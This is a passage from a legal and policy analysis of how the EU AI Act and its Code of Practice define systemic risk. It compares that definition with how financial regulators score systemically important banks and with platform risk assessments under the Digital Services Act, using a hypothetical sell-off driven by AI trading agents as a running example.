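They admit that the wording is inconclusive, because market impact is still a separate requirement. Under the Digital Services Act, which has the same legal basis, systemic risks do not need to affect the market.

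The broader reading still seems more convincing. The Code's examples include child sexual abuse material and risks to public mental health and non-human welfare. It would be strange to make providers consider these harms and then count only their financial cost.

The word "significant" is vague on either reading, because there is no minimum number of victims or minimum loss in euros. The figure of 10,000 business users does not provide one, because it concerns the impact of a model as a whole, not any particular risk.

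Reach also doesn't fully capture who gets hurt. Röttger and colleagues define a model's reach as the number of people who interact with it directly, leaving out indirect exposure because almost every internet user would otherwise be within reach of a major model. But in herd selling, many of the victims would be savers who had never used an AI agent. The definition of systemic risk can still cover harm to them, because a market impact can come from negative effects on society as well as from reach.

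### Spread across the value chain

The third essential characteristic requires only that the impact could spread at scale across the value chain.

Hacker and colleagues call this kind of spread "vertical", meaning that a problem passes from a model into the products and services that other companies build with it. Insecure code written by a model would spread this way if thousands of software companies used it. Hacker and colleagues contrast this with the "horizontal" spread among users that concerns the Digital Services Act. A fake video that users share a million times spreads horizontally.

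Many harms spread both vertically and horizontally. In herd selling, the shared tendency to sell would pass vertically from the model to thousands of companies. The panic could then spread horizontally to human investors, who have no connection with the model.

It is less clear whether horizontal spread can satisfy the condition by itself. The value chain includes end users, so a harm that reaches millions of people through the provider's own chatbot should qualify even if no other company is involved. A single fake video is more doubtful, because it can spread without further help from the model. But the provider could look at the risk more broadly, since a model that lets millions of people make such videos has already spread the ability to cause harm at scale.

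The Code's own list points towards this flexible approach. The drafters treated biological risks as systemic even though a biological weapon would spread disease through a population and not through software companies. In that case, access to dangerous help is presumably what spreads through the value chain.

The condition fits less well when a harm involves several providers. If half the agents in a sell-off ran on one company's model and half on another's, each provider might see only part of the problem. Hacker and colleagues treat this as a separate level of systemic risk, in which institutions use different models that fail in similar ways because they share training data or design. The definition does not exclude this risk, since it refers to general-purpose models in the plural. But under the Code, each provider assesses the risks stemming from its own model, so it would have to consider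 how that model behaves alongside its competitors' models.

### The six contributing characteristics

The contributing characteristics describe what makes a risk grow, spread or become difficult to contain.

| Characteristic | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Capability-dependent | The risk increases with the model's capabilities or may emerge at the frontier | Agents make bigger trades as they become better at finance |
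| Reach-dependent | The risk increases as more people or companies use the model | A slightly misleading answer about voting matters more with 100 million users |
| High velocity | The harm can happen faster than anyone can respond | Agents crash a market in minutes |
| Compounding or cascading | The risk can trigger other systemic risks or a chain reaction | A failure in the power grid shuts down hospitals and payment systems |
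| Difficult or impossible to reverse | The harm is permanent, or repairing it takes extraordinary effort, time or resources | A model helps to destroy a rare ecosystem |
| Asymmetric impact | A few people or events can cause disproportionate harm | One criminal uses a model to attack hundreds of companies |

These characteristics have no weights or thresholds, unlike the indicator scores that regulators use to identify systemically important banks. A risk could be systemic with only one of the six, but having all six would not make it systemic if it lacked an essential characteristic. Two careful providers could analyse the same risk and reach different conclusions.

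This gives providers a lot of freedom, but they must still interpret the appendix in good faith. A provider could hardly dismiss a very likely and very serious risk just because it develops slowly.

Capability-dependence overlaps heavily with the specificity test. On the level reading, any risk specific to high-impact capabilities also increases with capability. The reverse is not true, because a risk can rise gradually from one generation of models to the next without ever being much greater in the best models. Reach-dependence is more useful because it considers a model's reach, which the specificity test largely leaves out.

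The other four characteristics mostly suit sudden disasters. Herd selling would fit them well, since a single false news report could set off a crash within minutes and the losses could bring down other companies. By contrast, if doctors gradually lost their diagnostic skills because they relied on a model, the harm would depend on the model's reach and might be hard to reverse, but it would be slow, and no small group would trigger it.

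None of the six characteristics is compulsory, so the Code does not exclude the slow harm. But a provider that ranked risks by how many of the characteristics they have would put the case of the doctors near the bottom. Providers would do better to ask how bad the harm could become and whether anyone would notice in time.

Hacker and colleagues propose different criteria, based on definitions of systemic risk from finance, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems. Their criteria are the scale and scope of the damage, collective harm, potential irreversibility, and complexity that allows failures to cascade. The last two closely match items in the Code.

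Collective harm, or damage greater than the sum of the harms to individuals, has no direct equivalent among the six characteristics. If a model caused thousands of unfair court decisions, each would hurt the people involved, but together they could also destroy public trust in the courts. A provider could still count such harm as an effect on society as a whole. The Code would be clearer if it listed collective harm as a characteristic, particularly because such harm can build up slowly.

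Some providers also have their own ways of choosing risks. OpenAI, for instance, publishes selection criteria that differ from the Code's.

### Uncertainty as a legal category

A more fundamental criticism is that the concept of systemic risk is too uncertain to guide anyone. Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the AI Act "institutionalises" uncertainty about general-purpose AI rather than resolving it. In this view, "systemic risk" is mainly a label for the fact that nobody knows what these models will do to society, and the Act makes that uncertainty a permanent part of the law by attaching legal duties to the label.

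Carey argues that the law puts off the real decision about which risks matter. The clearest example is the definition of high-impact capabilities, which Carey calls recursive because the standard rises as the best models improve. Another is the compute threshold, which is based on past models although it is meant to deal with future ones.

The science behind a rule may change. Carey gives the example of EU fishing rules, which regulated the mesh size of nets so that small fish could escape. Scientists later questioned catching the large fish, because this left a weaker breeding stock. Research on the harms of general-purpose AI is much less settled than fisheries science, so early rules could prove just as mistaken.

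These arguments show that the definition is unpredictable, but they don't show that it is meaningless, because at any given time the Commission can compare a model with its competitors and decide whether it is among the best. Any duty that covers unnamed risks will also involve some uncertainty. Carey does not claim that general-purpose AI should go unregulated.

Carey argues more convincingly that, because the Act leaves so much open, the companies that create the risks also do much of the work of defining them. Carey expects them to favour risks they can measure with technical tests, and cites an earlier draft of the Code that left fundamental rights off the main list of risks. The final Code still relies heavily on the providers' judgement.

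Carey also sees a gap in the Act's distinction between models and systems. A model cannot do anything until someone builds it into a system, such as a chatbot or a trading agent, and much of the harm occurs in those systems. Yet it is the model's provider that must assess systemic risk. The company that builds the system has far fewer duties unless its product falls into one of the Act's high-risk categories.

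A recital in the Code partly addresses this by saying that providers should consider, as far as they can reasonably foresee, the systems and software that might contain their model. For herd selling, this would mean considering how customers connect agents to bank accounts and trading platforms. But a provider may know little about what its customers have built, especially if they downloaded the model and run it on their own computers.

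## How financial regulators decide what is systemic

A provider that cannot see how its customers use a model is in a similar position to a bank, which knows its own loans but not those of its competitors. No single bank can tell whether every bank has lent to the same failing industry, so financial regulators look for systemic risk using data that banks must give them.

In finance, a risk is systemic if one failure can spread through connected institutions until the whole system stops working, so that people can no longer make payments or healthy companies can no longer borrow. The collapse of the American investment bank Lehman Brothers in September 2008 spread this way. A money market fund, which savers treat almost like a bank account, had lent to Lehman and could no longer repay its investors in full. Investors then pulled out of similar funds, which had been lending to ordinary companies,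 and some of those companies struggled to finance their daily business although they had no dealings with Lehman.

### From payment systems to the whole economy

Hacker and colleagues trace systemic risk as a policy concept to the Lamfalussy report of 1990, in which a committee of central banks studied netting. In netting, banks offset what they owe each other and pay only the difference. If one bank owes another €100 million and is owed €90 million, it pays €10 million. This reduces the sums that change hands, but if one bank cannot pay, the others may face unexpected losses and fail to pay in turn. In 1998, the EU adopted a directive to reduce such risks in payment and securities settlement systems.

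Before 2008, supervisors mostly checked whether each institution was sound by itself. The financial crisis showed that these checks revealed little about the system as a whole, because many banks held securities backed by the same kind of American mortgages and suffered losses together.

In 2010, the EU set up the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) to watch the financial system as a whole. Article 2(c) of its founding regulation defined systemic risk as a risk of disruption in the financial system that could have "serious negative consequences for the internal market and the real economy". Under the regulation, every type of financial intermediary, market and infrastructure could be systemically important to some degree.

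The ESRB's definition covers risks to the financial system, wherever they come from. The AI Act, by contrast, covers risks to something as broad as "society as a whole", but only if they are specific to high-impact capabilities.

### How the Basel score works

In 2009, the International Monetary Fund, the Bank for International Settlements and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation internationally, proposed three main criteria for judging whether an institution is systemically important:

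- **Size:** how much of the financial system's business it does.
- **Interconnectedness:** how far its problems would spread to other institutions.
- **Substitutability:** how easily others could take over its services if it failed.

They also warned that whether a bank is systemic depends on economic conditions, since one that could fail harmlessly in good times might cause others to fail during a crisis.

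The Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, turned these ideas into a score and added two categories, cross-border activity and complexity. The FSB used this method to name the first group of global systemically important banks in November 2011, according to its *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025).

The current rules are in the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks*. Supervisors collect data from a sample that includes the world's 75 largest banks. For each of 13 indicators, they divide each bank's amount by the total for the sample and multiply by 10,000, which gives a score in basis points (hundredths of a percent). A bank with €2 trillion of the sample's €100 trillion in exposures would score 200 for size.

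The table works this out for an invented bank that dominates payments and the safekeeping of other investors' assets.

| Category | Indicators | Bank's share of the sample | Category score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures | 2% | 200 |
| Cross-border activity | Foreign claims; foreign liabilities | 1.2%; 1.6% | 140 |
| Interconnectedness | Claims on financial firms; debts to them; securities issued | 1.8%; 1.5%; 2.1% | 180 |
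| Substitutability | Assets in safekeeping; payments; underwriting; trading volume | 9%; 9%; 3%; 3% | 700, capped at 500 |
| Complexity | Privately traded derivatives; hard-to-value assets; securities held for trading or sale | 1%; 0.8%; 0.6% | 80 |

Each category counts for 20%, so the bank's final score is the average of its five category scores: (200 + 140 + 180 + 500 + 80) ÷ 5 = 220. Within a category, the indicators have equal weight, except that underwriting and trading volume each count half as much as either of the other two substitutability indicators.

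The cut-off is 130, so this bank is systemically important. Scores from 130 to 229 fall in the first of several buckets, each 100 points wide, and banks in higher buckets must hold more capital to absorb losses. Without the cap on substitutability, the bank would score 260 and move up to the second bucket. The Committee introduced the cap after finding in 2013 that the substitutability category affected some banks' results more than intended.

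The score measures how much damage a bank's failure would do, not how likely the bank is to fail, so even a very safe bank can be systemically important. The AI Act, by contrast, defines risk as a combination of probability and severity.

The latest list of global systemically important banks came out on 25 November 2026. It names the same 29 banks as the year before, according to *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026), a report from the Chinese business outlet Yicai (第一财经). BNP Paribas moved up to the third bucket, and the Japanese bank MUFG moved down to the first. The extra capital requirement is 1% for banks in the first bucket, 1.5% in the second and 2% in the third.

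### How finance recognises a new source of risk

The Basel score ranks banks by features that regulators already know to be dangerous. It would not reveal, for example, that a new technology had made all banks easier to attack. Bodies such as the ESRB have to notice this kind of change.

The ESRB brings together central banks and financial supervisors from across the EU, and the president of the European Central Bank (ECB) chairs it. It can issue warnings about risks and recommend what to do about them, but it cannot give binding orders. Those who receive a recommendation must act on it or explain why they have not.

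The ESRB's board raised its rating of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March 2026 to "severe" in June, according to the ESRB's *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026). It then issued a warning about frontier AI models, dated 25 June. The ESRB had found that these models could discover software flaws, write code to exploit them and carry out full-scale attacks autonomously, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESRB warning on frontier AI models and ECB writes to significant institutions* (2026). It concluded that these capabilities were a source of systemic risk to the EU's financial system.

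The ESRB expects the models to strengthen cyber defences eventually but to favour attackers in the short to medium term. It also sees a strategic risk in the EU's dependence on AI companies based elsewhere, according to PYMNTS's *Banking Regulators Warn That AI Could Threaten Financial System* (2026). The Bank of England published a similar argument about cyber attacks on the same day.

Cyber offence is already one of the Code's four specified risks, so the ESRB's warning did not identify a new risk for AI providers, but it shows how differently a financial authority decides what is systemic. The ESRB started from the system it protects and asked what could disrupt it. The ESRB counts a model as "frontier" if it is advanced and can materially affect cyber attack or defence, according to MFSA's *Frontier AI Models Could Strain Cyber Resilience in the Financial System* (2026), a notice from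 Malta's financial regulator. It did not need to show that the risk was specific to the capabilities of the best models.

In its warning, the ESRB (2026) lists the AI Act among the relevant laws and calls for a coordinated response that includes AI providers. But the warning has less force than a rule. The ESRB does not supervise AI companies, and the warning does not oblige any of them to change a model.

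Financial authorities have also described a risk very close to herd selling. *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports on a speech by Christine Lagarde, who leads both the ECB and the ESRB. Nearly nine in ten significant euro area banks already use generative AI, and AI agents are starting to take on more discretion in areas such as trading strategies. The article warns that many firms relying on similar models could react in the same way.

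In November, the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warned about heavy reliance on a few outside technology providers. A study in the same review found that a shared AI technology can expose financial firms to common risks even when they use it for different tasks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). If one bank used a model to assess borrowers and another bank used the same model to detect fraud, a single fault could disrupt both.

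These findings would help a provider compile its list of candidate risks. Measure 2.1 of the Code does not mention the ESRB or the ECB, so the provider would probably find their work through its own research, unless the AI Office passed it on.

### How the financial approach compares with the Code

The Basel score serves a different purpose from the Code's characteristics. Regulators use it to identify systemically important banks, so its closest equivalent in the AI Act is the 10^25 threshold for models. The search for further systemic risks under the Code is closer to the ESRB's work, except that each provider does it alone.

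That difference matters for herd selling because each provider may see only part of the problem. If three providers each supplied a fifth of the agents, an authority with data from all three would see that together they supplied 60%, and could test whether their models tend to sell at the same time.

Bank supervisors have this kind of data. The Basel Committee says that banks supply the figures for the Basel score and national authorities validate them. Banks with exposures above €200 billion must also publish their 13 indicators. The Committee publishes the sample totals and the cut-off, so outsiders can check the calculation, and a bank cannot avoid the list by arguing that its failure would not matter much.

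Supervisors still use judgement, and can add a bank that scores below the cut-off. But the Basel Committee expects them to override the score only in rare cases, with well-documented evidence. It also expects a bank's home supervisor to give a stronger justification for lowering the bank's capital requirement than for raising it, and the reverse applies to other authorities.

The Code gives the provider much more discretion, even though a provider has a more direct interest in the result than a bank's home supervisor does. A comparable rule would require more evidence to reject a candidate risk than to include it. It would be fairly easy to add because it does not depend on measuring the risk precisely.

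Copying the Basel method in full would be harder, because banks already keep standardised accounts, while AI providers have no equivalent record of what their models do when customers use them. Providers also know things about their models that an authority could not easily learn from reported figures. The AI Office could start by collecting a few common figures from every major provider, such as how many companies let a model's agents spend money without human approval. It could then see a build-up across the market that no single provider could see.

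### What the financial approach misses

Regulators had plenty of data before 2008 and still missed much of the danger. The American insurer AIG had sold contracts promising to compensate banks and other investors if mortgage-backed securities defaulted. When the securities lost value, AIG could not meet its obligations, and the US authorities gave it a loan of up to $85 billion. Firms traded such contracts privately, and regulators did not fully know who had bought and sold them.

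The Basel score now includes privately traded derivatives, but the Committee chose its indicators after it had learned from the crisis what to count. Regulators would probably also choose some AI indicators only after the harm had occurred, because they cannot design a measure for a harm that nobody has thought of.

The score also depends on each bank's share of the total. If every bank in the sample doubled its holdings of hard-to-value assets, no bank's score would change, although the system would probably be more dangerous. Likewise, a thousand small firms using the same trading agent could cause a crash without any of them coming near the cut-off.

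The failure of a bank with a low score can still spread. Silicon Valley Bank was never on the global list, but in March 2023 the US authorities invoked a systemic risk exception to protect all its depositors. They feared that customers would otherwise rush to withdraw deposits from other banks.

Lagarde (2026), who heads the ESRB, argued in a March lecture that the world is moving from risks that people can measure and model to "genuine uncertainty". Her argument weakens the case for copying financial indicators into AI law but strengthens the case for a public body that keeps watching the system, since a formula cannot detect a danger its designers did not foresee.

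### Did the AI Act borrow from finance?

The AI Act shares the term "systemic risk" with financial regulation, but there is better evidence that the Act borrowed from other digital laws than from financial rules. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (Kutterer, 2024) analyses the December 2023 political deal on the Act. The deal's rules for models follow the structure of the Digital Services Act (DSA), with basic duties for everyone and heavier ones for the most important companies. The procedure for contesting a model's classification resembles one in the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest online platforms.

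Kutterer uses finance only as a loose comparison. He describes systemic risk as "ripple effects" that can reach a whole ecosystem, and cites the financial education website Investopedia for the idea. Kutterer also found no common method for defining systemic risk at the time.

The ESRB's definition of systemic risk refers to consequences for the internal market, and the AI Act requires a significant impact on the Union market. Hacker and colleagues think a purely economic reading of the Act's condition would suit the financial origins of systemic risk better than it suits AI. The drafters may have copied the condition from the ESRB's definition, but the similarity could also come from the Act's legal basis, which is about the internal market.

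The two approaches differ considerably in substance. Hacker and colleagues argue that tying systemic risk to the capabilities of individual models contradicts decades of research in fields such as finance, which focuses on how the parts of a system interact. They also cite earlier work suggesting that the AI Act's concept is more about precaution under uncertainty than known threats to the stability of a clearly defined system.

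Palumbo (2026) explains in *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation* why the financial concept of systemic risk is hard to apply outside finance. "Systemic" could mean that a risk comes from a technological system, such as a widely used model, or that it threatens a system in society, such as public debate. Palumbo thinks the AI Act and the DSA cover both. Systemic risk was difficult to define even in finance, and Palumbo points out that no unified theory explains how it works in society as a whole.

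A central bank can usually tell when payments have stopped or companies can no longer borrow. It is much harder to tell when public debate has stopped working, or how much one AI model contributed to that. The same difficulty arises under the DSA, which does not define systemic risk.

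## The open-ended risk duty in the Digital Services Act

Since 2023, the Digital Services Act (DSA) has required the largest online platforms and search engines to look for systemic risks. Like the Code, it names some risks that every company must assess and leaves each company to find any others. It is the closest EU precedent for the search under Measure 2.1, and companies have already done three rounds of assessments under it.

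In those rounds, platforms almost never named a risk outside the DSA's list. They started to write about some newer dangers, such as addictive design, but often after legislators, campaigners or the Commission had drawn attention to them.

### What Articles 33 to 35 require

Article 33 covers services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Board for Digital Services, in which national regulators work with the Commission, drew on assessments from 23 platforms and two search engines for its second annual report (2026). The platforms include Facebook and TikTok, as well as Booking.com, Pornhub and Wikipedia.

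Under Article 34, the provider of each service must identify, analyse and assess "any systemic risks" that stem from the service's design, functioning or use. The assessment must include four categories:

- the spread of illegal content
- negative effects on fundamental rights
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security
- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health, minors, and physical and mental well-being

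For the last three, providers must consider both actual and foreseeable effects. Palumbo reads the list as open-ended, so providers may have to add other systemic risks case by case.

Article 34 also lists factors that can raise or lower these risks, including recommender systems (the algorithms that choose what each user sees), content moderation, advertising, and deliberate manipulation of the service. Providers must also consider regional and linguistic differences, since a moderation system that works well in English may miss hate speech in Maltese.

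Providers repeat the assessment every year and before they launch a feature likely to have a critical impact on the risks. Article 35 requires them to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks they find. An independent auditor checks compliance, and the provider publishes the assessment and the audit. Researchers vetted by regulators can also request a platform's data to study systemic risks.

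### What the assessments contained

No assessments were public until late 2024. Between 22 November and 4 December, 19 of the 25 designated services published theirs, according to DSA Observatory's *DSA risk assessment reports* (2024).

Sullivan (2025) points out in *Systemic Risk Assessments Hold Clues for EU Platform Enforcement* that none of those 19 offered its own definition of systemic risk. The Commission had given little guidance, so companies and auditors largely invented their own methods. Sullivan still found the reports useful, because they explain how products such as Apple's App Store work in more detail than most users could otherwise see.

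Social media platforms rate risks so differently that a reader cannot tell from the ratings which platform is more dangerous. In *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures*, Watolla (2026) examined the platforms' first two rounds of reports. Snapchat rated the severity of risks on a three-level scale, Pinterest used four levels, TikTok used five, and Google used no scale. Pinterest gave illegal content a single rating, while Facebook rated child sexual abuse material, hate speech and copyright infringement separately.

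Civil society groups were more critical:

- DSA Civil Society Coordination Group's *Initial Analysis on the First Round of Risk Assessments Reports* (2025) covers Google Search, YouTube, Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X. It concludes that the reports often left out specific risks or failed to mitigate them.
- Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration* compares the first two sets of published reports. The two organisations found no substantive progress in how platforms dealt with risks to elections and civic discourse.
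- ECNL's *Five Critical Lessons from Three Years of DSA Risk Assessments* (2026) reviews three rounds for Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. The reports became better organised and easier to read, but their content did not meaningfully improve.

ECNL, a non-profit that works on civic freedoms, focused on fundamental rights. None of the reports covered every right in the EU's Charter, although the DSA does not limit the duty to particular rights. TikTok rated its effects on all fundamental rights together as "medium", without explaining which rights were most at risk.

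Platforms also neglected evidence they already had. In the first half of 2025, YouTube received 483,750 complaints about its moderation decisions and reversed the decision in 247,357 cases, or about 51%. People are more likely to challenge bad decisions, so this does not mean that half of all its decisions were wrong. ECNL found that YouTube's risk assessment did not seriously discuss the error rate, even though wrongful removals affect freedom of expression.

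These groups are not neutral, since they want stricter enforcement and platforms had ignored research by some of them. However, *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act*, from the university-based Knight-Georgetown Institute, similarly found that the first assessments and audits included too little on platform design and few details of their data and methods.

### Did platforms name risks outside the four categories?

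Watolla found one notable exception to the four categories, a "Deceptive and Misleading" category that Meta added for Facebook and Instagram. It covers attempts to deceive or defraud users, usually for personal gain. Liberties and EPD also describe it as an addition to the risks that the DSA requires Facebook to assess.

Even this is a weak example of a new risk, because fraud is illegal and much of Meta's category would fit under illegal content. Other platforms mostly divided the four categories into smaller ones, such as terrorist content and hate speech. TikTok's list grew from ten risks in 2023 to twelve in 2025, but the additions concerned online well-being and unsafe products, which the DSA's categories already cover.

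According to Sullivan, Wikipedia regards being blocked across a whole country as its biggest risk. Wikipedia left this out of its assessment because it did not consider such blocking a systemic risk in the EU, or clearly linked to the service's design, functioning or use. That is a reasonable reading, since a government would do the blocking. The example also shows how much the result depends on the provider's own view of what "systemic" means.

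Platforms may have noticed new risks without adding new categories, because "fundamental rights" and "mental well-being" are broad enough to cover almost any harm from social media. It is therefore more useful to ask whether platforms noticed new harms within the existing categories.

The Code's four specified risks are much narrower than those listed in the Digital Services Act. If AI providers also assess only the risks on their list, they will leave out far more than platforms did.

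### Who raised addictive design first?

Addictive design means features that make it hard to stop using a service, such as autoplaying videos or endless feeds. The European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2026) notes that the DSA does not use the term. But Recital 83 mentions interface design that may stimulate "behavioural addictions", so legislators had already identified the problem in 2022.

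Isola, in *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under DSA*, compares the 2023–2025 reports from TikTok, Facebook and Instagram. TikTok's reports changed as outside pressure grew:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2023 | TikTok's first assessment lists ten risks, none explicitly about excessive use |
| November 2023 | Amnesty International publishes research on TikTok's feed and children's mental health |
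| December 2023 | The European Parliament asks the Commission to address addictive design under Articles 34 and 35 |
| Early 2024 | The Commission opens proceedings against TikTok, partly over addictive design |
| Later in 2024 | TikTok adds a risk category that includes online well-being |
| February 2026 | The Commission preliminarily finds that TikTok's addictive design breaches the DSA |

TikTok did not say that the proceedings prompted the new category. Isola thinks the timing is unlikely to be a coincidence. That seems right, although timing alone cannot prove that the proceedings were the cause.

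Google is an exception. In its first-round report, it explicitly considered the risk that YouTube could stimulate behavioural addictions in children. Its measures included reminders to take a break and turning off autoplay on supervised accounts. The DSA Civil Society Coordination Group found that the reports for Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X did not sufficiently assess or mitigate this risk.

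In its report, X acknowledged that heavy use of social media might increase depression and suicidal thoughts, but the measure it offered was a ban on promoting suicide or self-harm. The ban might protect people from some harmful posts, but it would not stop anyone from using X too much.

Facebook and Instagram still had no separate risk category for addictive design in 2025. Meta explained that every risk it assesses can affect health, so it counts health effects when it rates severity. This approach has some logic, but it makes addictive design easy to overlook. A rating for hate speech can include the distress that hateful posts cause, but the approach doesn't require Meta to assess whether the endless feed is itself harmful.

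By 2025, some online shops had started to mention the problem. According to the European Board for Digital Services, Shein wrote that unlimited scrolling could encourage people to stay too long and spend compulsively. Although Shein had acknowledged this risk, the Commission opened proceedings against it in February 2026, partly over whether its measures were adequate.

The Commission's case against TikTok also concerns the quality of TikTok's risk assessment. In its preliminary findings, the Commission criticised TikTok for disregarding signs of compulsive use, such as how much time minors spend on the app at night. TikTok called the findings "categorically false", according to Stokel-Walker (2026) in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*.

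In November 2026, the Commission made another preliminary finding against TikTok, this time over the "rabbit hole effect" of its recommender system, where feeds repeatedly show people content that could harm their mental health (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*). Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, points out that the finding closely echoes Amnesty's research, the first part of which was already three years old.

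### Generative AI, monetisation and the role of auditors

It is harder to tell who first raised generative AI as a risk. According to Sullivan, the Commission was asking platforms about it before they published their first assessments. But those assessments were confidential at the time, so some companies may have told the Commission about the risk before it asked.

In the second report of the European Board for Digital Services, many of the companies' examples of AI risks involve outsiders misusing AI. Online marketplaces, for instance, worried about fake reviews that look real. Civil society groups paid more attention to the AI tools that platforms had built into their own services. Save the Children Denmark warned that the risk from these tools "may currently be overlooked", because children can come across them without seeking them out. The Commission's DSA proceedings over sexualised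 images from Grok concern one such tool, a chatbot built into X.

Civil society groups also pressed platforms to examine monetisation, the ways they let people earn money from their posts. A platform that pays for views may reward people for posting false or shocking material. What to Fix's *De-Risking Social Media Monetisation* reviews the third-year reports of seven social media services and concludes that none assessed these risks adequately. Several services had launched or withdrawn monetisation features during the year, which gave them an obvious reason to reassess the risks.

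Auditors were badly placed to raise new risks. Sullivan explains that they had no objective criteria for judging a risk assessment, so the company often set out what the law required and the auditor checked the company's work against that. Where the Commission was already investigating a company's risk assessment, most auditors declined to give an opinion on it, though X's auditor did give one.

Under the Code, too, an outside expert who only checks whether a company followed its own method is unlikely to find a risk that the method misses.

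### What the Board's annual reports add

Article 35 requires the European Board for Digital Services to report each year on the most prominent and recurrent systemic risks. The Board could therefore notice a danger that appears on several platforms even if each company treats it as minor.

The first report came out in November 2025. Its main findings concerned mental health, the protection of minors and new technologies such as generative AI, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Digital Services Act report lays out landscape of systemic risks online*.

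Watolla argues that the report mostly summarised what companies and outside groups had already published. It followed the DSA's four categories in order and did not explain which risks were most common or how they varied between countries. The Board extended the category on elections and public security to cover the treatment of public figures and false information during disasters, but Watolla could not trace which companies or groups had raised these concerns.

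Watolla's further criticism, that the Board covers only harms that have already happened, seems to be a misreading. The Board wrote that it was not giving an overview of risks that had materialised, and it explained in its second report that a risk of harm differs from actual harm.

The second report, from July 2026, includes some risks that no platform had identified, provided that several independent experts supported them. This is a promising way to recognise new risks because it does not depend on companies reporting them. But the Board says that nothing in the report is guidance on complying with Articles 34 and 35, so a platform could still leave these risks out of its own risk assessment.

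The Code is stronger on this point because signatories must take relevant information from the AI Office and the Scientific Panel into account when they list candidate risks. The nearest equivalent in the DSA is only a recital (90), under which platforms should use the best available information and test their assumptions with the people most affected.

### How the two laws differ

| | Digital Services Act | AI Act and the Code |
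|---|---|---|
| Who must look for risks | Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Providers of the most advanced models |
| Definition of systemic risk | None | Three conditions in Article 3(65) |
| Risks that companies must assess | Four broad categories, set by law | Four specific risks, set by the Code |
| Other risks | "Any" systemic risk | Risks that meet the three conditions |
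| Main source of risk | The design, functioning or use of a service | The capabilities of the most advanced models |
| Outside checks | A yearly audit of compliance | External tests for risks the provider has identified |
| What the public sees | The assessment and audit, sometimes with redactions | Summaries, only where necessary |

The biggest difference is that the AI Act ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities, so an AI provider can argue that a harm is not systemic because weaker models cause it just as readily. A platform's duty under the Digital Services Act depends on its number of users, so it must assess a harm even if much smaller or older platforms cause the same harm.

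Hacker and colleagues think this makes the DSA better at identifying systemic risk. They also prefer its attention to services in use, since many harms depend on how a model and a platform interact. For example, a model might write a thousand misleading posts, and a recommender system might then show the most provocative ones to millions of people.

Palumbo sees less difference between the two laws in practice. The AI Act's definition includes harm to "society as a whole", which could cover almost anything, even though the definition looks like a closed list. Both also aim to protect much the same interests, such as public health and fundamental rights.

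Palumbo is right about the kinds of harm, but the AI Act still has its specificity test, and the DSA has no equivalent.

Experience with the DSA nevertheless suggests that changing the AI Act's definition would not be enough. Platforms had a much broader duty, with no specificity test, but still kept to the DSA's listed categories, probably because following them is the safest way to show compliance, while naming an extra risk creates more work and gives regulators something else to enforce. AI providers have the same incentives.

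### Does vagueness help the law adapt?

Critics of the DSA argue that, without a definition of systemic risk, companies and officials end up negotiating what counts as one. Hacker and colleagues summarise several versions of this criticism. One is that turning broad values into specific duties always involves political choices, so the most powerful participants may get their way. Another is that computer scientists, lawyers and social scientists can study the same platform and reach incompatible conclusions about its risks, with no agreed way to decide between them.

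Enforcement can also become a negotiation. Sullivan suggests that, without clear guidance, the Commission may find it easier to press companies for binding commitments than to prove in court that an assessment was inadequate. The public would then learn what one company had agreed to change, but other companies might still not know what the law requires.

The main defence of a vague duty is that it can cover dangers nobody foresaw. The European Board for Digital Services makes this argument about children, saying the DSA allows "flexible identification" of harmful features. Legislators do not have to amend the law each time a platform introduces a new way to keep teenagers online.

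The example of addictive design only partly supports this reply. The Commission could treat endless scrolling as a systemic risk even though Article 34 does not mention it. But Recital 83 mentions addictive interfaces, so legislators had foreseen the danger. Even so, the first preliminary finding on addictive design came more than three years after the DSA was adopted in 2022.

The DSA's flexibility seems to depend more on the regulator than on the companies. The open-ended duty is valuable because it lets the Commission act on a new risk once it has noticed one, but it has not made most platforms look very hard for new risks.

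### Models inside large platforms

Some companies fall under both laws. Meta, for example, must already assess systemic risks for Facebook and Instagram under the DSA, and it has built an AI image generator called Imagine into both platforms.

Recital 118 of the AI Act is meant to keep companies from having to do the same work twice. If a model is part of a very large platform or search engine that follows the DSA's risk rules, the corresponding duties in the AI Act are presumed fulfilled, unless significant systemic risks that the DSA does not cover "emerge and are identified" in the model.

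The presumption could weaken the search for new risks. It holds until somebody identifies a risk that the DSA does not cover, and a company that can rely on it has less reason to look for one. It is also unclear which risks the DSA does not cover, since Article 34 refers to "any" systemic risk. The most likely are probably dangers that do not come from the platform itself, such as someone using a model to help build a biological weapon.

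The presumption should also be limited to the model's role in the platform. Suppose a company builds a model into its search engine and also sells it to businesses, whose agents use it to manage cash. In its DSA assessment, the company would examine the search engine and have no reason to consider herd selling, so it would make little sense to presume that it had assessed that risk.

The July 2026 amendments to the AI Act left Article 55 and the definitions of risk unchanged, so model providers have the same underlying duties as before. The overlap with the DSA has still become more important.

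On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. The Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives OpenAI until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties. OpenAI has also signed the Code, so it will have to look for systemic risks under both the Act and the Code.

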